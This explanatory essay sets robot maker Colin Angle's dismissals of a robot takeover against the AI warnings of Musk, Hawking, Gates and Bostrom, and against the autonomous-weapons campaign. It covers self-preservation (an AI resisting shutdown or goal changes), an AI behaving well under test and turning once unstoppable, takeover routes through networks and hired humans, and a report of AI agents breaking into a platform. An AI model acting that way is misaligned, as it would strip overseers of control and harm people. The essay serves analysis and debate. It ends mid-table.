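# Colin Angle on killer robots and superintelligent AI

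## Colin Angle and the AI warnings of 2014 to 2017

Colin Angle is an American roboticist and businessman who founded iRobot in 1990 with Rodney Brooks, his professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Helen Greiner, a fellow MIT graduate. He had also worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where, according to iRobot's biography of him, he helped design the experimental rovers that led to Sojourner, which explored Mars in 1997. iRobot became known for two very different robots, the PackBot and the Roomba. Soldiers used the PackBot, a small tracked robot operated mostly by remote control, to look into caves and deal with bombs from a distance. The Roomba, on sale from 2002, vacuumed floors on its own. Interviewers tended to ask Angle, as the maker of both, whether robots would one day take over, and he told them no.

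Angle became chief executive of iRobot in 1997, according to exechange. In 2016 he sold the defence business, which left iRobot a maker of household robots. Amazon agreed to buy the company in 2022, but the deal collapsed on 29 January 2024 amid opposition from European regulators. The same day, iRobot (2024) announced that Angle had stepped down as chairman and chief executive, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company was preparing to lay off 350 people, about 31% of its staff. iRobot filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘It’s a cage match’*, reported that Angle mainly blamed Chinese competition. During the years of the AI warnings, he was running a company whose customers had to feel at ease with a robot in the house, so he had a commercial interest in the public staying calm.

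The warnings concerned superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Human-level AI is less capable. It can do roughly the full range of mental work a person can. In popular use, a killer robot is any robot that kills, including the Terminator. In arms-control policy, the term means an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch (2017) uses it in this sense. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each use of force before the machine acts. A drone whose pilot picks the target and fires has a human in the loop, so it is not a killer robot in the policy sense.

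### What Musk, Hawking and Gates said

Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gave the best-known warning off the cuff. On 24 October 2014, at an MIT conference on aeronautics, an audience member asked him about AI. Musk guessed that it was probably "our biggest existential threat" and added, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He was referring to stories in which a man wrongly trusts his pentagram and holy water to control the demon. Headlines repeated the phrase, including Kedmey's (2014) *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. Musk's proposal was milder than his language. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. The year before, he had joined a $40 million investment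 in Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain, and he told CNBC that he wanted to keep an eye on what was going on in the field.

The physicist Stephen Hawking described the mechanism more specifically in a BBC interview aired on 2 December 2014. He said that primitive forms of AI had proved very useful (his own speech system used one to predict his next words), but that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He said such an AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) added its own comparison to the Terminator films. The passage it quoted from Hawking, which Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* gives in full, does not mention robots.

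In late January 2015, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, answered a Reddit user who had asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned." He expected that machines would first do a lot of jobs without being superintelligent, which should be positive if people managed it well, and that a few decades later their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He added that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned. A week earlier, in an interview quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Bill Gates*, he had said that he was "certainly not in the camp" that wanted to stop AI or slow it down. His warning is the mildest of the warnings and the only one that puts the danger decades away.

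Musk's position had hardened by 15 July 2017, when he spoke to the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked him whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk replied that robots would do everything better than people, but he was more worried about AI as "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" (KDNK, *Elon Musk Warns Governors*, 2017). He now wanted regulation before AI caused any harm, because he thought reacting afterwards would be too late. He argued that shareholders would object if a company paused to check its system while its rival kept going, so only a regulator could make every team stop at once. Some of the governors doubted the wisdom of regulating a technology still in development, and Musk told them that government should first gain insight into the research.

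Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, reported that Musk told the governors his bigger concern was AI in the network, which could start a war with fake news, spoofed email accounts and false press releases. In one scenario, an AI did this to push up the value of defence investments. Musk also mentioned armed robots, but as a comment on public complacency. He said people would not know how to react to AI until they "see robots going down the street killing people" (The Sociable, *AI is so ethereal that people don’t understand its ‘existential risk’*, 2017). Anyone who heard only that line could reasonably have concluded that Musk was afraid of robots.

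### The argument behind the warnings

None of these men set out a full argument in the remarks that made the news. The Fiscal Times (2015) traced Musk's concerns, and through them Gates's, to Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford. Musk had recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 while calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) presents the strongest version of the argument.

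Bostrom did not predict a date. Human-level AI might come within years, later this century or not for centuries, as Wikipedia's *Superintelligence* summarises him, and his claim is about what would follow. Designing AI is itself mental work. A system that can do the full range of human mental work can therefore help to design its successor, which will be better at designing the one after that. Bostrom wrote the speed of this process as a ratio:

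rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, the effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of it, the effort rises with the system's own intelligence, and if recalcitrance stays constant, the system's intelligence grows exponentially. If each improvement becomes harder in proportion to the system's ability, the two effects cancel, growth is steady, and people have time to respond. Disagreement about a sudden "intelligence explosion" is largely disagreement about recalcitrance. Bostrom gave reasons for thinking it might be low at the critical point, but he had no way to measure it.

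Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out two years before the book in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A system might plan better than any human and use that ability to make as many paper clips as possible. The thesis implies that intelligence will not correct a bad goal, so a fast rise in ability could be harmful. It does not imply that an AI will have a bad goal.

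The same paper describes instrumental convergence, the idea that does most to explain the fear of losing control. Bostrom used the term to mean that very different final goals call for similar intermediate ones. Whatever its goal, a system can usually achieve more of it with more money, computing power and raw material, and can do nothing toward it once switched off. A sufficiently capable system therefore has a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, even though no programmer gave it a wish for power or a fear of death. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, since a system with a new goal would stop serving the old one.

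None of this requires malice. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI with the goal of making people smile finds that the most reliable method is to paralyse their facial muscles into a permanent grin. Bostrom argued that engineers could not count on catching and fixing such behaviour in testing. A system intelligent enough to understand its situation would behave well while it was weak, because good behaviour keeps it running, and would change course when people could no longer stop it. Good conduct in a test is therefore poor evidence of good conduct later, and experience with weaker machines would be hard to use against the argument even if it were wrong.

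A robot body is also unnecessary, at least at the start. In *Superintelligence*, an earlier short essay with the same title as the book, Bostrom (2009) wrote that humanity owes its position on Earth to its brains, not its muscles or teeth. A system with a network connection could earn or steal money, hire people, deceive them or break into other computers, as in Musk's story of a war begun by fake press releases. Physical power does matter in the end. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a seminar outline of the book's reasoning, includes the premise that the system has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on Earth under its control. The claim is that a system with enough intelligence could obtain the physical means from others, including factory owners.

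The conclusion is more guarded than the talk of demons. In the outline, existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, which is itself "a serious possibility". "Default" here means what happens if nobody intervenes successfully, and much of the book is a search for ways to prevent it. The argument applies to agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over time by choosing among actions. A program that answers a question and then stops has little use for resources or for its own survival, so a critic can accept every step of the argument and still deny that anyone needs to build such agents.

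### The campaign against autonomous weapons

A person can find the warnings about superintelligent AI far-fetched and still want to outlaw killer robots. The campaign for a ban ran through the same years and involved some of the same famous people, but its case is about machines far short of human-level AI.

Its first open letter appeared on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, a large research meeting. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as ones that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who fit set criteria. The definition excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans make the targeting decisions. The signatories thought such weapons feasible "within years, not decades", and their main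 argument was about cost. They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare and expensive materials, so once one major power built them, others would follow. Mass production would then make them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and terrorists and dictators would get them through the black market. The signatories granted that replacing soldiers with machines saves lives on the side that owns the machines, but noted that it also makes going to war easier. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would not cover defensive systems and does not specify how much control is meaningful.

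Company founders sent the second letter to the United Nations in August 2017. It was released on the day a UN group of experts on autonomous weapons had been due to meet for the first time, a meeting cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions. The letter had been signed by 116 founders from 26 countries at its release, and *Open Letter to UN*, a page from the organiser's university, UNSW, later put the total at 137 from 28. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) urges governments to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, and ends by asking them to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The call for a ban was in the accompanying press release, and the letter itself does not use the word. Morris (2017) pointed out this difference in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total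 Ban on Robotic Weapons*, although the article's headline does not reflect it.

Toby Walsh, the Australian AI researcher who helped organise the letter, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that in the short term he worried "more about stupid AI than smart AI". He meant machines that would make life-and-death decisions without being able to comply with the laws of war. This danger comes from a lack of ability, so a better machine might reduce it, whereas the danger Bostrom described grows as machines become more able. Keeping a human in the loop addresses much of Walsh's short-term worry, but it would not contain a superintelligence that could deceive that human.

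Even for weapons, the safeguard of human control is imprecise. Ryan Gariepy, the chief technology officer of Clearpath Robotics and the first person to sign the 2017 letter, told IEEE Spectrum that he knew of no feature an outsider could easily check to tell when a weapon has become fully autonomous. He also asked whether a person authorising such a system authorises the release of a single weapon or the pursuit of a target for a set time, either of which an official could describe as human control.

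Musk signed both letters and Hawking signed the 2015 one, which helps to explain why newspaper readers took killer robots and superintelligence for one subject. Angle is not on the 2017 list of signatories, and neither is Brooks, Greiner or anyone else from iRobot. He is also missing from the notable 2015 signatories named by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) and from the longer selection in Ecohustler's *Slaughterbots*, but those include only a few dozen of more than 34,000 names, so he could still have signed.

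The absence of Angle's signature is weak evidence of his views. In July 2015 iRobot was still selling robots to the US military, which would have made signing awkward. By August 2017 it had left that business, and Angle could have signed as the head of a household-robot company. The founder of Cafe X Technologies, a maker of robot coffee bars, did sign. Angle may have disagreed with the letter, or nobody may have asked him.

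## What Angle said about robots, weapons and human-level AI

Angle seems never to have set out his views on killer robots or superintelligence at length. They are recorded only in scattered interview answers, many given while he was promoting a product. The two earliest are in a journalist's words. The closest any interviewer came to asking about superintelligence was a 2019 question about a Roomba with human-level intelligence.

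### Armed robots and the takeover

Angle's one known remark on armed robots is paraphrased in Gizmodo's *iRobot CEO Talks Past, Present and Future of Robotics*. The article is undated, but it presents a webcam robot called ConnectR as iRobot's way into care for the elderly, which suggests it is from about 2007 or 2008. According to the Gizmodo writer, Angle argued that robots would make soldiers slower to shoot. A soldier clearing a building may have to fire first to stay alive, but a robot's operator risks only the machine, so he can use non-lethal force or wait. The writer called this the "shoot second" principle. It would hold even for armed robots, which the military was starting to introduce, because a human would always be "in the loop".

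Only those two short phrases are in quotation marks. The writer added that there would therefore be no "autonomous killer robots that annihilate humanity", which sounds like the writer's own flourish (the same article jokes that in Japan three out of every two people are over 150). The important word, "always", may not be Angle's either. iRobot could design its own robots to wait for an operator, but it couldn't control what other manufacturers built or what armies would later want. For the remark to hold as a forecast, armies would need some reason to keep the operator once they could do without one, and the article gives none.

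In an undated PBS question-and-answer page, *Colin Angle*, Angle described how iRobot engineers had mounted a paintball gun on a PackBot for the company's annual paintball contest. He said they learned "a lot about how difficult it is to operate a robot" when everything around it is moving, and that the experience influenced some of their later control interfaces. Engineers can address that difficulty with better controls or by letting the robot do more of the work itself, but the second option weakens the safeguard.

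The first record of Angle's view on a robot takeover is again second-hand. The programme note for WBUR's *Robots Among Us*, a radio interview broadcast in July 2009, reports him as saying that robots won't take over the world but will merge with us, and already are doing so. He is quoted directly on a takeover in a March 2014 New Scientist interview, *iRobot’s Colin Angle on why people build strong attachments to robots* (Biever, 2014). Asked at what point people should start to be scared of robots as they became more skilled, he said, "A robot takeover is not going to happen."

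He gave no reason, then turned to what he thought would be stranger. He said implants could already restore lost hearing and would one day give people better hearing than they were born with. He expected changes of that kind long before any humanoid robot took his job or took over. This second half of his answer makes a weaker claim than the first, since it only says which will come sooner. It also shows that he pictured a takeover as one by humanoid robots. Musk made his remark about summoning the demon seven months later, so Angle was responding to films rather than to such warnings.

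No reply by Angle to Musk or Hawking by name is known from 2014 to 2017. *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), published in Fortune in March 2015, featured five people who thought the warnings of Musk, Hawking and Gates excessive, but Angle was not among them. Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded Palm Computing and the machine-intelligence company Numenta, said outright that there would be no intelligence explosion. This addressed the argument directly and went further than anything Angle said. Deborah Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, came closer to Angle's subject. She held that even a drone that picks its own targets depends on people, because designers set the limits of its decisions and someone has to judge it reliable enough to use. The people she described are much less directly involved in firing than the human in the Gizmodo article, who is there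 for every shot.

### Remarks from 2017 and 2019

The best-known quotation comes from a November 2017 Xconomy interview, *IRobot’s Colin Angle on the Home Run of Robotics (It’s Not A.I.)*, in which the interviewer asked Angle about hype and reality in robotics. Angle said that every two-year-old is passionate about whales, dinosaurs and robots, and that the industry can never keep up with what people have imagined since that age. He included himself, saying that in 1990 he would have predicted that iRobot would grow into a diversified company with androids, but about 90% of its revenue came from vacuuming. He said he was "depressed and excited at the same time" because of "this massive disconnect between our fears and worries and expectations of robots" and what was really happening.

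Angle did think that people's fears of robots had little to do with real robots. But he said the same of their hopes, and nearly everything around the quotation is about hopes. He was explaining why he sold vacuum cleaners when he had wanted to build androids. He did not mention AI in that explanation, and the interviewer's next question was about jobs.

Angle also said in Axios' *Where robot-makers go wrong* (2017) that the world was "just about none of the way" to achieving the potential of robots, while advising other manufacturers to build simple, rugged machines. The remark implies that he expected far more capable robots, though it gives no date for them. It can be misread as reassurance because it also implies that the robots of 2017 were feeble.

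He went further in a long interview with the AI researcher Lex Fridman in September 2019 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Colin Angle*, machine transcript). Fridman began by asking whether the Roomba followed Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 short story. The laws require a robot to avoid harming humans, obey orders and protect itself, in that order of priority. Angle replied that following them would take a profound understanding of the robot's world, the consequences of its actions and itself, so they would not be "a relevant bar for decades to come". He added that the Roomba did comply in a sense, without any intent of its own, because its designers had made it safe, helpful and durable.

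Later Fridman asked whether Angle dreamed of a Roomba with human-level intelligence that he could chat to over a beer on a Friday night. Angle said he would "absolutely" have the chat, and thought people could have a meaningful conversation with a machine that had nothing resembling human-level intelligence. Of human-level intelligence itself, he said "not in my lifetime."

This is Angle's only recorded forecast about human-level AI, and it answered a question about a Roomba, which has a small processor and has to be kept affordable. He could have believed that AI running in a data centre would reach human level decades earlier, but Fridman did not ask him about that.

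Musk came up in that interview during a discussion of whether self-driving cars need lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, or can manage with cameras. Angle thought Musk was right that vision would win in the end, though he suggested a cheap lidar as a backup. Neither Angle nor the interviewer mentioned Musk's warnings about AI.

Other interviewers were just as gentle. Biever's interview ends with Angle's answer about a takeover, and Biever asked no follow-up. Fridman mentioned the public's anxiety about robots and blamed it partly on science fiction, but he then asked about privacy, and Angle answered that question. Direct criticism of these remarks is hard to find. About the sharpest challenge came from a member of the public on the PBS page, who told Angle that a future full of "robot friends" seemed worrisome. Angle answered by describing what robots could do for older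 people.

### Why he thought robots were hard

Angle rarely argued for his view that robots would not take over, but it probably came from the difficulty of building them, which he often talked about. He learned some of those difficulties as a student at MIT, where he built Genghis, a six-legged robot that walked over rough ground without a powerful computer. For his master's thesis he built a more ambitious six-legged robot. Each leg had its own microprocessor and could move in four independent ways, and the robot carried hundreds of sensors. He told Axios that it ran for about seven minutes on average before something failed.

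A little arithmetic shows how that happens. If a robot stops whenever any one of its parts fails, and the parts fail independently at a steady rate, then

average running time of the robot = average running time of one part ÷ number of parts

A robot built from 300 parts that each last 35 hours would last seven minutes. (These figures are illustrative, not Angle's.) An engineer can buy better parts, which costs money, or use fewer. Angle chose to use fewer for the rest of his time at iRobot.

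The same problem separates a demonstration from a product. A demonstration has to work once, with its builders standing by, while a Roomba has to work for months in the home of someone who cannot repair it. Angle told Huang (2012), in *The iRobot Q&A*, that in software the step from demonstration to product might take weeks, or might be skipped, leaving users to put up with the crashes. In robotics the gap was much larger. When Huang asked what had surprised him most in his years at iRobot, Angle said it was "that it would take so long".

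Angle also objected to the cost of humanoid robots. "Building robot versions of people is very expensive," he said in Engadget's *iRobot CEO Colin Angle on the shortcomings of humanoid robots (video)* (2013), and he saw no reason to build one to push a vacuum cleaner when the vacuum cleaner could steer itself under the couch. He told IBTimes UK in 2014 that a human-sized robot pushing an upright vacuum was "a ridiculous notion". He considered legs a poor choice because engineers could use wheels, which nature does not have. His first robots had cost as much as the hours he spent milling their aluminium parts. He told Fridman that once iRobot was moulding plastic in bulk, he could estimate the cost of a Roomba by weighing it.

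Sensing was harder to make cheap. Angle spent years trying to imitate human skin, which he considered an amazing sensor, before he gave up and relied on a cheap camera and a lot of computing power. He estimated that processors good enough for machine vision had reached consumer prices only around 2017. Even then, machine vision was in some ways harder in a home than on a road, because floors come in an almost endless variety of colours, patterns and textures. Safety was easier because his robots were light and slow, and "if they bump into your foot, you think it's funny."

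A robot that could see a room still might not know which room it was in. In 2017, 27 years after iRobot was founded, Angle told Xconomy that he would have loved to work on a robot that fetched him a beer, but "I really haven't figured out where the kitchen is." By 2019 a Roomba could build a map, and its owner could label the rooms and tell it to clean the kitchen. Angle saw no point in giving a robot an arm until it knew where things were, but one that could find the refrigerator might also be able to find the handle.

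Angle told a visitor to the PBS page who wanted a laundry-folding robot that "low-cost manipulation is still hard", and in 2017 he still named dexterous manipulation as an obstacle. A robot vacuum doesn't have to handle objects, but a laundry-folding robot has to keep working out what it is holding, because a shirt changes shape whenever something touches it.

In *Autonomy is not intelligence*, published in December 2019, Angle (2019) wrote that experts had wrongly equated a robot's intelligence with its autonomy, meaning its ability to carry out a task without step-by-step direction. A Roomba that cleans on schedule is autonomous but not intelligent. To become intelligent, it would first have to respond to people. It should clean under the highchair right away when a parent wants a baby's spilled dinner gone, and ask before driving through a puddle of unknown liquid. It would also have to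 cooperate with other machines, for instance by calling a mopping robot to the puddle, and eventually become part of a system that runs the whole house. A few months earlier, Angle had told Fridman that after a career spent making robots autonomous, he was now working on making them "less autonomous".

The essay is about housework, but it complicates the older remark on weapons. If autonomy does not require intelligence, a weapon with very little intelligence could select and attack targets on its own, so the difficulty of building clever robots would not protect people from it. Angle also expected that, with enough answers from its owner, the robot would learn which puddles to clean and stop asking. That is sensible for a vacuum cleaner, but armed robots were supposed to keep a human in the loop.

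### Ageing societies and public trust

Angle also argued for more than a decade that robots would have to help look after the old, because populations are ageing and there will be too few young people to do it. He made this argument to Gizmodo when discussing ConnectR, which was meant to let a doctor or nurse look in on a patient at home. On the PBS page he imagined robots that would bring medicine on time and help people to get around, and called it "not an if, but a when". By 2017 he was describing this to Xconomy as "the home run of robotics". He argued that without such help, old people would lose their independence and living standards would fall. He accepted that robots would change work, as the dishwasher had, but expected the industry to employ "a ton of people".

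Angle saw a shortage of robots as the danger to worry about. His argument is serious, but it does not bear on whether a very capable AI would be safe. It also implies a large market for iRobot.

In the summer of 2017, Angle's comment to Reuters about sharing the maps that Roombas make of homes set off a row over privacy. iRobot quickly clarified that it would not sell customers' data or share it without consent. IEEE Spectrum (2017) wrote that the company probably had not deserved the controversy. Two years later, Angle told Fridman that trust over data was "make or break" for iRobot, and that images from the robot's camera stayed on the robot. He also said that customers were upset by a breach but then bought the cheapest product in the shop, and that he would sell fewer Roombas if he printed his privacy commitments on the box.

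His remarks may still have been sincere, since someone who only wanted to sell robots would be unlikely to keep saying how little they could do. But low expectations also suited iRobot, because people who had given up on a robot maid were less likely to be disappointed by a Roomba. The engineers had thought about this from the start. One of the Roomba's inventors recalled in Nautilus that they had called the prototype DustPuppy so that people would forgive its messes as they would a puppy's.

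### Familiar Machines & Magic

On 4 May 2026 Angle unveiled the Familiar, a robot he said he had wanted to build for 30 years. His new company, Familiar Machines & Magic, makes the furry, four-legged companion, which looks something like a small bear. It does no housework and does not speak. Crowe (2026) described how it works in *Inside Colin Angle’s bid to build companion robots*. A compact AI model uses sound and vision to interpret the owner's face, gestures and tone of voice. A second system, which the company trained on thousands of very short stories, chooses a response to suit the situation, the robot's memories and the personality it has developed. It might greet someone coming home from work, or nudge a person who has been staring at a phone for too long. All of this runs on the robot, which makes it quicker and avoids streaming video outside the house. The company plans to start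 selling it in 2027, for about what it costs to keep a dog.

Angle told Crowe that he wanted a "hyper-loyal, above-animal-level intelligence little creature" that would look out for its owner. That was more ambitious than anything he had announced for the Roomba, and he no longer talked as if progress had to be slow. He said in TechRadar's *'This is the robot I wanted to build forever'* that what the company was doing had been "impossible 6 months ago" and that the best AI model for the job changed every month.

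His opinion of humanoids had changed less. He had joined the board of Boston Dynamics, which builds them, and thought they made sense in industry, but that it would be "a long time" before they had a place in the home. TechRadar's reporter remembered him saying years earlier that useful humanoids would not reach homes until 2050. Part of the problem is that a human shape raises people's expectations. In TechFirst's *Just maybe, the robot you actually want isn't a humanoid*, Angle said that nobody wants a smart speaker to tidy the room until someone gives it a human shape, whereas people don't know what an abstract bear is supposed to do.

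The robot has met more scepticism than Angle's remarks about takeovers did, most of it commercial. TechFirst's interviewer put the failure rate of consumer companion robots so far at roughly 100% and said he was still betting on humanoids. Angle admitted to Crowe that the field had seen "more failures than successes". In August, Banino (2026) asked in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* whether the Familiar would just replace one digital distraction with another. Ira Renfrew, the company's co-founder, replied that it had no screen and that the business would not profit from the time people spent with it. He wanted owners to end up "more connected to your life, not more attached to the machine". Nobody can test whether a robot that people are meant to bond with can have that effect until it is on sale.

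Angle came closest to discussing AI risk that year in the TechRadar interview. The reporter paraphrased him as saying that earlier companies had relied too heavily on handing control to AI and letting it operate in what Angle called "very challenging and questionable arenas", such as privacy and security. "We can avoid all of this," he said. Those are reasonable worries about a machine with cameras and microphones in the sitting room, but they are very different from Bostrom's. Angle also named John Hammond, the owner of the theme park in *Jurassic Park*, as a hero for wanting to give people something real, though he conceded that building dinosaurs had been Hammond's "big misstep".

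## Do the limits of real robots answer the warnings?

Angle's long struggle with robots suggests an argument against the warnings. The argument is that an AI would need large numbers of capable robots to take over, but robots are clumsy, expensive and slow to improve, so a takeover is a remote danger. Nobody, including Angle, is on record as making exactly this argument, but it is a natural conclusion to draw when a robot maker says there will be no robot takeover.

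Angle had plenty of evidence that robots were clumsy and expensive, but he offered none that an AI would need robots to do harm. Without that claim, his argument does not answer Hawking or Bostrom. Interviewers tended to assume the claim was true. WBUR's *We Hardly Understand Anything* (2016), the programme note for a radio interview with Rodney Brooks, promised to explain why Hawking and Musk were "wrong to fear the future of robots", although Hawking had described an AI that redesigns itself.

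### Whether a dangerous AI needs a body

Angle himself gave a reason to doubt that they do. In his 2017 interview with Xconomy, he said that AI had been able to "rocket past robotics" because it kept to the digital world, while "we poor robot guys" were still looking for the kitchen. He was complaining about his own field, but if AI advances faster by avoiding the physical world, the slow progress of robots is very weak evidence about the progress of AI. Bostrom's argument starts with software on a network, which a shortage of good robots would not delay.

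Imagine a perfect planner, cleverer than any human, inside a vacuum cleaner with wheels, a brush and no network connection. It can refuse to clean. It can block a doorway or wait at the top of the stairs for someone to trip over it, which would be nasty but would probably work only once. Its owner can pick it up and take out the battery. Now imagine a software agent with no more than ordinary human ability but with an email account, a bank card and a way into other computers. It can copy itself, impersonate people and pay them to do whatever it can't. The agent is much more dangerous than the vacuum cleaner, although it is less intelligent and has no body, because it has access to things that matter. (By 2017 owners could start a real Roomba through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. A perfect planner in one of those would be a software agent with a brush.)

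Brooks did not worry about superintelligence, but he too thought the danger lay in networks. Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, asked him which risks were real, and Brooks named security as the big one. He said banking, road tolls and much else now depended on chains of connected computers with insecure parts. He expected governments, criminals or lone hackers to exploit them, and thought this much more likely than a self-aware AI doing something wilful. According to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, summarised by Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, OpenAI's AI agents, none of which were robots, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

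A sceptic can reply that an AI able to break into computers would still be far from able to run the world. It would need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which depend on workers to mine, weld and transport materials. If it turned against these workers, it would soon stop working, unless it had robots to replace them or could keep enough people on its side.

Even very successful robots rely heavily on people. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, described how people keep Waymo's driverless taxis running. Staff in a control centre advise cars that get into difficulty, and other workers clean the cars and plug them in. When a passenger leaves a door open, Waymo pays someone about $20, through an app called Honk, to close it.

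This is a good argument about permanent control, because while robots remain bad, an AI would depend on human cooperation that people could withdraw. It is a weaker argument about safety, because an AI could do great damage before it needed to run a power station. The Honk workers also show that people can be hired cheaply for physical tasks. Someone who accepts $20 to close a car door does not need to know who wants it closed, or why. An AI with money could recruit people in the same way, though this would be harder once banks and the police were looking for it. The protection also weakens as robots improve.

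### How far away human-level AI is

Angle told Fridman in 2019 that human-level intelligence would not come in his lifetime, but he gave no reasons. Brooks had given several the year before. Ford asked each of his interviewees for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, and only two let him print their answers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029, and Brooks said 2200, which he called just a guess.

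Much of Brooks's case came from comparing robots with animals. He told Ford that engineers had nothing "anywhere near as good as an insect" at learning from a few examples, adapting to the world or simply moving. Hands were a particular problem. A person with a plastic grabber, the kind used to reach light bulbs, can do things with it that no robot could do, so a better mechanical hand would not be enough. Brooks had recently assembled some IKEA furniture and reckoned that it took about 200 different feats of dexterity. He thought his own company's robots might manage a rough demonstration of one with a few months' work. He also described each AI program as "an idiot savant living in a sea of now", with no sense of one day following another.

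Brooks was also sceptical about the pace of research. Backpropagation, the method neural networks use to learn from their errors, dates from the 1980s, and researchers largely wrote it off for years along with perhaps a hundred other ideas. Nobody could have known it would be the one to succeed. Brooks thought further progress would take hundreds more algorithms, and that nobody could predict when they would arrive.

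When Ford brought up Musk's demon, Brooks compared the fear to that of Parisians who saw the first hot-air balloons and worried that the passengers would lose their souls. He said that nobody had a clue what such an AI would look like, and that it would come very gradually, into a world that had changed in the meantime. But if nobody knows what it will look like, nobody can be sure that it will come gradually, and Bostrom's intelligence explosion is the possibility that it will come suddenly.

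Brooks's argument about minds has held up poorly. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A computer has checked every step of the proof.

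Other results bear more directly on the abilities Brooks found missing. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players must discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The model learned quickly from little experience, although in tidy, turn-based worlds with no slippery objects to handle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

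Human mental work includes more than mathematics and puzzle games, so these results do not settle when human-level AI will arrive, but they make 2200 look much too late. Brooks also named dexterity as one of the hurdles on the way to human-level AI, and AI has advanced remarkably far without clearing it.

Brooks has been much more accurate about robots' bodies. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that the current generation of humanoid robots would never become good with their hands. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gave Brooks's reasons in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*, a Fortune article that first ran the same month. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch. AI companies can train on huge stores of recorded speech and images, but they have nothing similar for touch. Tesla and Figure, two makers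 of humanoids, were training theirs on videos of people doing tasks, and a video does not record how hard anyone is pressing. Brooks called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

In January 2026 Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would stay "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036. He wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that by the middle of the year nobody had shown even a laboratory robot that could get around an ordinary American home with its steps and clutter, and that the homes in the companies' videos were "movie sets". He also expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, which conflicts with Angle's hope of selling an "above-animal-level" companion in 2027.

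Brooks makes wheeled robots for warehouses, so he has a commercial reason to dislike humanoids. But people who doubt forecasts about household robots have usually been right. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

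The best evidence against Brooks came in the autumn of 2026, when Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced Google DeepMind's new model for controlling robots. The model turns camera images and instructions in words into movement. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot took metal brackets from loose bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the right containers. It succeeded 96% of the time. The trial showed a humanoid doing practical work, and Brooks had complained in January that humanoids had demonstrated none.

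It is hard to say how good the result is. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long each took or whether the robot kept pace with the line. One failure in 25 is also a lot for a factory. If failures are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. Some household jobs went worse. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, gave the rates for three of them:

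| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
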